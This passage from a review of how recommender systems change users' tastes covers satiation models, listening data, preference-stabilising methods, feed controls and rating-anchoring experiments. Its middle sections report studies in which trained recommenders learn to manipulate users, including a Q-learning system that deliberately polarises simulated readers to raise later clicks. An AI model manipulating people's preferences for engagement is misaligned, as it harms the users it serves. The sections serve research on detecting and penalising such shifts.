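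The correction works only if the system follows Ana's present reactions. A system that relied on her average rating over the past year would keep showing woodworking long after she had tired of it. The model also treats each item's satiation separately, but Leqi and colleagues point out that someone sick of pizza from one restaurant would probably avoid the pizzeria down the road too. Replacing one woodworking video with another might therefore give Ana no rest from the subject.

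If all items have the same b, k and λ, the best policy is to show each in turn and then start again. Leqi and colleagues proved that a greedy system, which always picks the most enjoyable item at that moment, does this even when it isn't given the three values.

When items differ, greedy recommendations can lower total enjoyment. Suppose woodworking has b = 1.75, cookery has b = 1, and there are three steps, with k = 0.5 and λ = 1 for both. The greedy app shows woodworking twice, for 1.75 and 1.25. Either item would then give 1, so the total is 4. If the app shows cookery second instead, Ana gets 1.75, 1 and 1.5, a total of 4.25. She enjoys the second step less, but the break from woodworking lets her enjoy it more at the third.

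The computing time needed to plan a whole sequence this way grows quickly. For five items and 30 steps, the best plan took 1,610 seconds to compute. Plans made in blocks of up to 15 steps took at most two seconds and achieved similar total enjoyment. A system that doesn't know how fast people tire has to find out first. Leqi and colleagues' method does this by showing each item many times in a row, which gives clean measurements but deliberately bores the user.

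Simpler methods discount repeats directly. In *Fatigue-aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models* (2020), an item becomes less appealing as more items of the same type appear before it in the list, which addresses the pizzeria problem. *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) describes a video recommender that estimates fatigue from how closely a video resembles those the user recently watched. The recommender placed fewer videos of the same category close together. This shows that the feed became less repetitive, but is weaker evidence that users felt less tired of it.

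### What repeated listening looks like

Researchers can observe repetition directly in music streaming because people play the same song many times. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, followed about 125,000 Deezer users through their first 40 encounters with songs from seven newly released albums. An encounter counted as a listen if it lasted at least 30 seconds. The chance of a listen rose at first, peaked around the twelfth encounter and then declined. For classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, the chance of a listen only declined.

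None of the rules above produces this curve alone. Mere exposure explains the rise and satiation the fall, while the classic albums fit the idea that further exposure has no effect once music is familiar. However, the rise is small, at less than one percentage point on the fitted curve from a starting level of about 79%, and the researchers note that the curve doesn't match the shape of the data well. The sample also contains only people who encountered a song 40 times within two months, so most were already fans.

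In a later study, *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), the same team grouped listeners by how often they returned to a song. Interest rose and then fell in groups with at least 17 encounters, but only fell in the group with 5 to 16. The gaps between listens stayed fairly stable and then lengthened, another sign of waning interest. The grouping partly creates these patterns, because people who lose interest early stop playing the song and end up in the group with few encounters.

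Laboratory studies are inconclusive on whether liking rises and then falls with repeated exposure. Sguerra and colleagues cite a review in which 50 of 57 studies of music preference were compatible with this pattern or with one part of it. They also cite a meta-analysis that found the pattern for most kinds of stimulus but the reverse for sounds.

The Deezer team also objects to moving a whole preference vector towards each item, as Curmei and colleagues' mere exposure rule does, because someone who discovers the Rolling Stones doesn't have to like the Beatles less. *Ex2Vec* therefore changes only the distance between the listener and the song they repeat, and lets that change fade with time. The same objection applies to the affinity-driven update, which keeps the preference vector at a fixed length.

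### Observations that would separate the rules

The rules differ most clearly when people see something they mildly dislike, take a break or come across a disappointing item. The table shows what each rule predicts for Ana's rating of one kind of video, assuming nothing else affects her.

| Rule | Repeated showing of a kind she mildly dislikes | A month away from the app | One unusually bad video |
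|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes | No change | No change | No lasting effect |
| Affinity-driven update | Falls further | No change | No lasting effect |
| Mere exposure | Rises | No change | No lasting effect |
| Operant conditioning | Rises or falls, depending on what she expected | No change | Falls, and may keep falling |
| Hedonic adaptation | Moves to her baseline, as it would without the videos | Moves to her baseline | No lasting effect |
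| Satiation | Falls | Recovers | No lasting effect |

If Ana dislikes the videos, repetition alone can't distinguish the affinity-driven update from satiation, because both lower her rating. A break from the videos can, because her rating would recover only under satiation. Repeating videos she likes would also distinguish the two, because the affinity-driven update raises her rating while satiation lowers it.

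Ordinary logs are poorly suited to these tests. A responsive app stops showing Ana videos she has tired of, so the logs miss the later decline in her interest. A proper test would require the platform to randomize how often each person sees an item and ask them to rate it before, during and after a break.

Random assignment would also help explain the growing similarity that Chaney and colleagues found. If two users choose the same videos only because the system ranks them highly for both, their new choices should diverge soon after the ranking stops. If the system has changed their tastes, some of the similarity should remain.

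## Recommenders designed to leave preferences unchanged

In most of the models described so far, the recommender changes users' tastes as a side effect of picking items they will like now. A recommender rewarded over a longer period can score higher by shifting users' tastes so that they are easier to please, because they will then click more later.

### Two ways to predict better

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become more predictable, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Users as a group can become more predictable because their interests change or because hard-to-predict users leave.

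Whether a recommender learns to change its users' preferences depends on its training. If training rewards only the next click, the system gets no credit for changing a user in a way that leads to more clicks next week. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so hidden, because it exists but training doesn't reinforce it. A new training procedure can start to reinforce it even if the stated goal stays the same.

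The main example is population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts the training settings. A copy that has made its users more predictable scores well at the next comparison and is duplicated.

Krueger and colleagues first tested this in a small game, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the present step but loses a full point at the next one. An agent whose training counts only the present step should therefore defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. With population-based training and large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for a later gain that their training was supposed to ignore. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value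 of each action, also failed the test in three of five runs, even though the researchers had set the weight on future reward to zero. Training a system only on immediate reward therefore does not guarantee that it will be short-sighted.

They then simulated a news site with several types of user and article. At each step one user arrives, a small neural network chooses the type of article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top always raises that type of user's interest in it. Users also come back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them.

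Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The simulation's rules guarantee some drift, and ordinary training produced drift too. When Krueger and colleagues compared systems of equal accuracy, population-based training shifted interests more than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it.

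They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each copy to a different group of users so that it can't benefit from the changes it causes. It worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed on the simulated news site.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

Reinforcement learning explicitly trains a system, by trial and error, to maximise total reward over a whole sequence of actions, such as a month of recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates a user's opinions to raise later engagement.

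Their argument starts from two effects of a recommendation. It leads to a click or no click, as the designers intend, and it may also change the user's interests, which affect every later click. If the system can get more reward through this second effect, then tampering is learnable. A trained system exploits tampering if it makes any recommendation that it wouldn't have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can apply this definition without finding an intention in the software, but only in a simulation, because they have to compare the system with one trained in that imaginary world.

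In their simulation, a site recommends 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds. Every article from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

Showing this user only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose, for illustration, that eight right-wing articles are enough to bring the user to the maximum. Those eight would get 0.8 clicks on average, and the 22 left-wing articles that follow would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

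Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on five simulated users, and it learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, even though they got few clicks, and mostly left-wing articles in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the polarisation rule doesn't affect, it served the user's existing tastes. The same three phases appeared with users the system had not been trained on.

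This trick depends on repulsion, in which opposing content pushes people further toward their existing views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule for this reaction on the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, but other experiments suggest that opposing content seldom has this effect. A recommender trained on people who don't react this way couldn't learn to exploit it, though it might find another way to influence them.

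The gain was also small. A crude comparison policy, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, performed about as well. Its random phase would also have polarised users a little, by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the harmful strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. But in this simulation at least, a company would give up little by choosing the safer strategy.

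### Why the best match still moves the user

In the second half of their paper, Dean and Morgenstern address this problem by changing the system's reward. Instead of the user's affinity for the item, the reward is the inner product of her current and initial preference vectors, p(t)·p(0), which is 1 if her tastes haven't changed and falls as they move away from where they started. Dean and Morgenstern call this goal stationary preferences, and they again define regret as the total shortfall from 1.

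Always showing Ana the item closest to her starting tastes can still shift them, because a user converges on any item that the app keeps repeating. If the closest item is 30° from her starting tastes, she ends up 30° from where she began, and each further showing adds 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.13, to the regret. Over 1,000 showings the regret is about 130, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of showings. Under the affinity goal, with a step size of 0.5, the same recommendations would have a total regret of at most 0.6.

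### Holding a user between items

Dean and Morgenstern propose picking at random from several items, with probabilities that make their pulls cancel on average. Suppose Ana starts at 0°, and the app shows her an item at 30° half the time and one at −30° the other half. With η = 0.5, seeing the first item moves her to 9°. If the second comes next, it moves her back to −2°.

To see where a random mix leads in general, write the piece that each showing adds to her vector, η(q·p)q, as η(qqᵀ)p. Here qqᵀ is the outer product of the item's vector with itself, a square table that holds the product of every pair of its entries. If the app shows item i with probability αᵢ, the average outer product is

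A = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + α₂q₂q₂ᵀ + …

and the average update, before rescaling, turns p into p + ηAp.

Multiplying a vector by A usually changes its direction. A vector that A only stretches is an eigenvector of A, and the stretch factor is its eigenvalue. If Ana's starting vector is an eigenvector, the average update only lengthens it, and rescaling then removes the extra length.

But this balance can be unstable. She will sometimes see the same item several times in a row by chance, which pushes her vector to one side. From there, each update, on average, multiplies the part of her vector along the starting direction by 1 + ηλ₁ and the perpendicular part by 1 + ηλ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two eigenvalues. Her vector returns to the starting direction if λ₁ is larger and drifts further away if λ₂ is larger. So for the balance to be stable, her starting vector has to be the dominant eigenvector, the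 one with the largest eigenvalue.

With equal weights and items at θ and −θ, the two eigenvalues are cos²θ and sin²θ. The table gives three cases.

| Items | Weights | λ₁ (along Ana's starting tastes) | λ₂ (at right angles) | What happens to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and −30° | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Stays near 0° |
| 50° and −50° | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Drifts towards 90° on one side |
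| 20° and −40° | 0.605 and 0.395 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Stays near 0° |

An item's sideways pull on Ana is proportional to cos θ × sin θ, because a more distant item pulls in a more different direction but she likes it less. This product is largest at 45°. If both items are closer than that and Ana drifts towards one, the pull of the other grows and brings her back. If both are further away, the pull of the item she is leaving weakens, so she keeps drifting. With items at 50° and −50°, she would end up liking one as much as she disliked the other.

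The uneven weights in the last row come from the same product, which is 0.32 for the item at 20° and 0.49 for the item at −40°. The nearer item must therefore appear about 1.5 times as often to balance the other. With equal weights, Ana's preference would settle at −10°, halfway between the items.

The 45° limit applies when there are two attributes. With three attributes, three items spaced evenly around Ana at 50° would keep her tastes in place, because the destabilising part is split between two directions (the eigenvalues are 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29). In general, the items have to surround the user's tastes. Dean and Morgenstern prove that suitable probabilities exist only if the user's starting vector is a sum of positive multiples of item vectors, after reversing the vectors of any items she dislikes. A further condition limits those multiples so that her vector is dominant. Standard optimisation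 software can check both conditions and choose the probabilities that give the largest gap between λ₁ and λ₂, which brings her tastes back fastest. There may be no such mix for a user whose tastes lie outside the range of the catalogue.

The app gets somewhat less approval with the mix. Ana's affinity for the items at 30° and −30° averages about 0.87, whereas her affinity for a single repeated item would climb towards 1.

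The approach still works fairly well if its assumption about how tastes change is wrong. Suppose tastes follow Curmei and colleagues' mere exposure rule, under which everyone moves towards every item. The pair of items at 30° and −30° would still keep Ana's tastes where they started, as would the pair at 50° and −50°. The uneven pair would need weights of 0.65 and 0.35. If an app used 0.605 and 0.395 instead, her tastes would settle about 3° from where they started.

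### How small the steps have to be

With a constant step size η, Ana's preference never settles, because every item shifts it a little. For the items at 30° and −30°, its typical (root mean square) distance from the start is about 14° with η = 0.5 and about 5° with η = 0.05. Both are less than the 30° it would move if the app repeated one of the two items.

Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee is for steps that shrink over time as η/(t + s). It requires

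η ≥ 8/(λ₁ − λ₂) and s ≥ 1 + 2C²η²M² log(2CMTη/δ),

where T is the number of recommendations, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, M measures how much the items' outer products vary (0.75 for this pair), and C is a constant below 175. For items at 30° and −30°, η must be at least 16. Taking C as 175, with 1,000 recommendations and a 5% chance of failure, s must be about 160 million. The first step is then 16 divided by 160 million, or one ten-millionth.

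With steps that small, the app could show Ana the item at 30° a thousand times in a row and move her by less than 0.003°. The guarantee therefore covers only people whose tastes hardly respond to what they see. Even for them, the guarantee is only that 1 − (p(t)·p(0))² is at most 4e²(s + 2)/(s + 1 + t). The first expression can never exceed 1, but the bound starts at about 30 and stays above 1 for more than eight billion recommendations, so it is uninformative until then.

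This is a weakness of the proof more than of the method. Dean and Morgenstern note that looser conditions are possible with a more complicated formula, and their simulation of 100 runs illustrates the convergence. The distances for constant steps also suggest that mixing items works roughly as intended at ordinary speeds.

A more practical obstacle is that the app must measure Ana's starting tastes. To maximise affinity, it only had to find an item on her side. Now it needs all her numbers, and the items it shows to measure them will change her tastes. Dean and Morgenstern prove that error-free ratings can distinguish her starting tastes from any similar ones if the items shown cover every attribute, which takes at least fifty items for fifty attributes. They assume that each item's effect on her is known, and they leave a method for noisy ratings to future work.

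### Estimating a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, don't assume that designers know the rule by which tastes change. Their method learns it from records of what a platform showed people and what they chose:

1. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from the history so far. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns this estimate into a probability for each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities match people's actual choices.
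2. Use the network to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a recommender that the platform hasn't launched.
3. Compare the result with a baseline of changes that seem acceptable, which Carroll and colleagues call safe shifts.

"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" proposes two baselines. The first is the user's starting preferences, which makes any change suspect. The second is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. Ideally, the second baseline would be the preferences the user would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can do that, but a random feed at least removes the recommender's own selection.

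The distance from a baseline is the score of a user's chosen items under the user's new preferences minus their score under the baseline preferences. Suppose the new recommender raises Ana's affinity for woodworking from 0.2 to 0.9, while a random feed would have raised it to 0.4. Each woodworking video she chooses then adds 0.7 to the distance from her initial preferences and 0.5 to the distance from the preferences she would have had with a random feed. During training, a penalised recommender's reward is the sum of the items' scores under her new preferences and both baselines, so it gets less reward for content that Ana would like only with her new preferences.

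Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The users' tastes were represented as angles on a circle and began around 130°. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting tastes toward either angle. The table shows total engagement per ten-step session, scored in three ways.

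| Recommender | Scored by present tastes | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender did best on the usual measure, but its users would have been indifferent, on average, to what they were now choosing if judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than under the short-sighted recommender.

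Those figures come from runs that used the true rule for how the simulated users changed. When the recommenders trained on the learned model instead, the penalty still raised the sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the learned model's scores were too high. It estimated a score of 1.28 for the long-term recommender in the table, based on users' starting tastes, when the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, so it would be more useful for comparing two designs than for deciding whether one is safe.

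With real users, a company could check the network's predictions of choices but not its estimates of preferences, whose accuracy depends on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they note that nobody has measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Their random baseline shifts preferences too, as random content does in the models of Rossi and colleagues and of Lankireddy and colleagues. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, it moved users towards the opposite attractor from the other recommenders, so "natural" is a questionable name for the shifts it produces.

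### Changes that people want

People often want their tastes to change. They take up jazz, lose interest in celebrity gossip or become curious about politics after an election, and a recommender that held them to last year's tastes would serve them badly. All of these researchers recognise this problem in some form. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding a system for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's original tastes, but object that someone who developed an interest in politics independently of the recommender would still see very little of it.

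The objection applies especially to stationary preferences. Suppose Ana joins an evening class and her tastes move 20° as a result, while the app keeps mixing items at 30° and −30° from her old tastes, with η = 0.05. On average, fifty videos would bring her back to within about 6° of where she began, because the mix that counteracts chance drift also counteracts changes she chose.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former because it leaves room for changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly suggest a recommender with several parts, in which the part that represents the user's interests doesn't use reinforcement learning. But a recommender can change preferences even without an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted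 recommender had no long-term goal and still shifted its users' preferences a lot.

Carroll and colleagues let the baseline move and treat a large departure from it as a reason to investigate. They accept that this will flag some harmless changes, because the comparison shows only whether the system caused a change, and a good recommendation can cause one too. If Ana discovers jazz through the app and is glad of it, her new taste still counts against the recommender, because a random feed would probably not have led her there.

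Krueger and colleagues' remark about arguments and evidence suggests judging a change in preferences by its cause. This fits ordinary moral intuitions better, since we rarely object when someone changes their mind after reading a good book. But a click log doesn't record why a video changed someone's mind, and it's unclear what would count as a good argument for a taste, such as liking jazz.

The remaining option is to ask people which changes they want. Ashton and Franklin argue that a solution requires knowledge of meta-preferences, people's preferences about their own preferences. This seems right, and only this option could distinguish Ana's evening class from a habit she regrets. But people whose tastes have already changed may approve of the change because of their new tastes, so an answer given beforehand is better evidence than one given afterwards.

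### When instructions and behaviour conflict

Platforms already let users state some of their wishes. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) announced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on posts, which Meta later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested". According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the original buttons temporarily raised or lowered the ranking score of the post and similar ones.

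On 13 October 2026, Meta brought a broader tool, "Your Algorithm", to Facebook. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* that the tool launched on Instagram for short videos in December 2025 and expanded there in June 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook users can add or remove interests in plain language through a chatbot prompt. Facebook may also ask them follow-up questions about what they liked or disliked.

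Such requests contain information that viewing records lack. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, points out that watch time alone can't reliably show why the reader was interested.

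The difficulty comes when people later act against their own requests. Meta says that Facebook recommendations can change within the same session, but that it combines users' instructions with its existing signals. Suppose an app counts Ana's request for no more woodworking as twenty skipped videos, and each woodworking video she finishes cancels one skip. After she finishes twenty, her request has no effect, although she never withdrew it. These numbers are invented, and users can't know the real ones. On Meta's Threads, people can address a request to the algorithm in a public post, and the request lasts three days. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta didn't disclose how it weighs these requests against other signals or what it does when preferences conflict.

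A full reset doesn't solve this either. Instagram offers one, but its recommender then starts learning again from what the person does, so an unwanted interest can return the same way. TikTok's topic controls reduce how often a subject appears but don't remove it entirely.

Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, so one click on a related article shouldn't end it. Users should also be able to suspend a single inferred interest and keep the rest, and platforms should explain what will be shown instead. A milder "show less" could still adapt to behaviour, provided its meaning is clear. European law requires less. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and the available ways to influence them, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't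 use profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

Testing whether a control works as described is easier than answering most questions about preferences. An auditor could exclude a topic, use the account normally for several weeks and count how often the topic reappeared. This test would not measure whether anyone's tastes had changed, and as Trattner notes, controls do little for people who never open the settings.

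How well controls work also depends on when people use them. If Ana has come to love woodworking because the app kept showing it, she'll probably ask for more. A limit she set in January, before her tastes changed, would protect her better. She might have told the app to keep any one hobby below a tenth of her feed for a year. But this would only help if the app kept applying the limit after she began to seek out more woodworking.

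## Laboratory tests of personalised and average ratings

Most of the systems described so far treat a rating as a measurement of taste with some random error. But some services show people a predicted rating before asking for theirs, and the prediction may influence the answer. The information systems researchers Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang have tested this in a long series of laboratory experiments. Participants see a predicted rating for something short, then watch, hear or read it and give their own rating.

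The predicted rating acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards itself. Earlier research on anchoring mostly used questions with a correct answer, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Ratings are a matter of taste, and someone who has just watched an episode ought to know whether they liked it.

### Random predictions for a sitcom

The early experiments appeared in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings*, from a 2011 workshop, and then in a 2013 journal paper, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* In the first experiment, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of the same little-known sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5 in half-star steps. Most of them saw a rating of 1.5 or 4.5, presented as a recommender system's prediction of their own rating. The researchers had made up these predictions and assigned them at random.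 Some people saw the prediction before the episode, some saw it after, and some saw it before with a warning that the system was at an early stage of development. A control group saw no prediction and rated the episode 3.22 on average.

| When the prediction appeared | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
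| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before, with the warning | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The timing made no significant difference. With the warning, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers concluded that people respond to how reliable the system seems as well as to the number it shows. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between effects of 0.70 and 0.25 could be due to chance.

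The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. Each person rated shows they knew, and the system then picked one they hadn't seen, with a predicted rating near the middle of the scale. It showed them the true prediction, a prediction raised by 1.5 stars, one lowered by 1.5 stars or no prediction. People who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 above the true prediction on average, and those who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 below. Ratings averaged 0.13 above the true prediction among people who saw it and 0.14 above among those who saw no prediction.

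In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then 40 more with predictions displayed. The researchers had altered 30 of these predictions up or down by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. Ratings moved in proportion, by about 0.35 stars for every star the prediction was altered.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, gives 0.35 per star as the general figure. But that figure comes from ratings of jokes, and the television experiments imply a smaller effect. A difference of 0.70 between people whose predictions were three stars apart is 0.23 per star, and the second experiment gives 0.17. The correlation between the alterations and a person's ratings of the jokes also varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87 with an average of 0.37, so some people showed no sign of following the altered predictions.

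### A personal prediction or everyone's average

Shops and film sites often show every visitor the same average rating, while a personalised prediction is about one visitor's tastes. In 2022 the team published a comparison of the two, again using jokes. According to the review by Adomavicius and colleagues, people gave higher ratings after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one, and the difference was similar for averages and personalised predictions shown alone. Showing both together, in either order, had about the same effect as showing one, though the personalised figure tended to have more influence. *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2016), a workshop paper, had reported the same pattern.

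So personalisation isn't necessary for this effect, but it changes which anchor each person sees. Suppose Ana would rate a film 4.5 and Ben would rate it 2.5 without seeing a number, and that each moves 35% of the way towards any number shown. A displayed average of 3.5 brings their ratings to 4.15 and 2.85, so they appear to disagree less than they do. Accurate personalised predictions would leave the ratings at 4.5 and 2.5. If the system wrongly predicts 3.5 for both, their ratings again move closer together, which seems to confirm its mistaken estimate that they have similar tastes.

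### Ranked lists without numbers

Many recommenders display only a ranked list. In *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2021) report three laboratory experiments in which neither personalised lists nor lists based on average ratings caused discernible bias in later ratings. The bias returned when the researchers added numerical ratings to the items.

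The test was less sensitive than the earlier ones because it had no equivalent of a low prediction. Nobody would believe a list of the items they were expected to like least. The test instead compared lists labelled as top recommendations with lists without that label, and it could have missed a small upward effect. But the lists with numbers did produce a bias, which suggests that the number is more responsible than the recommendation itself.

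This is a reason not to expect such anchoring in feeds that rank posts without displaying a predicted score. A ranked list still affects what people choose, however. In the MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues, recommending a film made people more likely to watch it.

### Liking it more or rating it higher

In Goizueta Business School's *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020), Bockstedt describes the effect as a bias in how people perceive an item, even after they have consumed it. The sitcom experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because a number shown after the episode had about the same effect as one shown before, even though it can't have changed how much anyone enjoyed watching. The researchers themselves concluded that anchoring probably happens when people form their answer.

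*You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a paper on MovieLens users' forecasts of their own ratings, notes that the same person rates the same item differently on different occasions. Someone who can't decide between three and four stars might choose four because of the prediction, and later remember the episode as a good one. The 2013 paper calls the rating a "constructed preference", one that people work out when asked.

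If the new opinion doesn't last, this is an outcome loop in Pagan and colleagues' scheme, which changes a person's response but not their taste. Adomavicius and colleagues say that little research has examined whether the bias lasts for a day, a week or a month. A better test of taste would ask people to rate the show again weeks later, without showing them a rating, and check whether they choose another episode.

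The team's experiments on prices come closer to measuring behaviour. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments in which people saw a predicted star rating for a digital song and then named a price from 0 to 99 cents. The predictions were random in the first experiment and altered versions of real ones in the second. In the third, people had to listen to a sample of each song immediately before naming a price. Higher displayed ratings raised the prices people named in all three experiments.

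According to the paper's online appendix, each additional star displayed added about 3.5 cents in the first experiment and about 2 cents in the other two. A one-star difference in the recommender's actual prediction was associated with a difference of 6 to 9 cents, so the displayed rating mattered less than the person's estimated taste. The 2022 review reports an effect of almost 20% per star. The appendix's models of proportional changes imply about 18% for the first experiment, but only about 13% and 10% for the others.

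These results rule out the explanation that people merely copy a number from one star scale to another. They also show that a seller could profit from inflated predictions. But they are weaker evidence that anyone enjoyed the songs more, because a buyer who has heard only a sample may reasonably take a high prediction as a sign that they will come to like the song, and so pay more for it.

### How biased ratings become training data

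The ratings go back into the system whether or not tastes change. Suppose the system predicts that Ana will give a video 4, when she would otherwise have given it 3. If her rating moves 35% of the way towards the prediction, she gives it 3.35. The system then records an error of 0.65 instead of 1, so it appears more accurate than it is and corrects its estimate of her preferences by less.

A single mistake of this kind fades. If 3.35 became the next prediction for the same video, Ana would rate it 3.12, and then 3.04. But a working system keeps making new mistakes, and it also uses her inflated rating to make predictions for people who resemble Ana.

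*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* simulates this process. Over time, the biased ratings made the system's predictions less accurate, and users consumed less relevant and less diverse items. Large biases did disproportionately more harm than small ones, and the harm was greater for items that were less popular or less distinctive. Ordinary prediction errors are enough to cause these effects, even if nobody manipulates the predictions.

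The size of the problem on a real platform is uncertain, partly because the simple formula in Ana's example fits the experiments only roughly. If everyone moved 35% of the way towards the prediction, showing unaltered predictions should reduce the spread of the errors by 35%. In the joke experiment, the standard deviation of the errors was 1.07 stars without predictions and 0.97 with them, a reduction of 9%, although the comparison is imperfect because only some participants rated jokes without predictions. In the second television experiment, it was 0.94 stars without predictions and 0.96 with them.

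This also makes old ratings hard to correct. Reversing the formula would turn Ana's 3.35 back into 3, but it would also turn an accurate 3.35 into 3 for someone who had ignored the prediction. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm that adjusts ratings known to be biased. The later simulation study found that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough and proposes two methods that use additional information from the platform.

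*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the predictions that MovieLens displays as a possible source of anchoring in its ratings. Several of the simulations described earlier start from MovieLens data, so they may have inherited some of this bias.

Displayed averages create another loop, because each new rating becomes part of the average that the next person sees. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, model an item that a proportion p of users would like if they knew nothing about other people's opinions. Each user after the first gives a positive rating with probability

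λp + (1 − λ)m,

where m is the proportion of positive ratings so far and 1 − λ is the weight of the crowd. Knyazev and Oosterhuis proved that the average is unbiased. Early luck is as likely to help an item as to hurt it, in the sense that the expected average is exactly p.

For any one item, however, early luck can last a long time. If the crowd's weight stays at 35%, algebra shows that a site needs roughly three times as many ratings to estimate p as well as it would without the crowd's influence. If the crowd's weight grows fast enough as ratings accumulate, the average may never settle at p.

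Knyazev and Oosterhuis cite an experiment in which separate groups chose from the same 48 songs. When people could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, the final rankings differed widely between groups, except for the very best and worst songs. The experiment measured downloads, not enjoyment, but it shows how early choices can affect the final ranking when everyone in a group sees the same download counts.

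### Displays that reduce the bias

A platform can also try to prevent the bias when it collects ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested seven ways of displaying predicted ratings for jokes. Each figure in the table is the difference between people's ratings when the researchers had raised the system's real prediction by one star and when they had lowered it by one star, after allowing for the original prediction.

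| Display | Difference in ratings (stars) |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary, such as a thumb up or down | 0.45 |

No display removed the bias. In the interview with Goizueta Business School, Bockstedt says that a precise number makes the bias stronger, but Adomavicius and colleagues found no detectable difference between precise and vague displays. They did find a difference between numerical and graphical displays.

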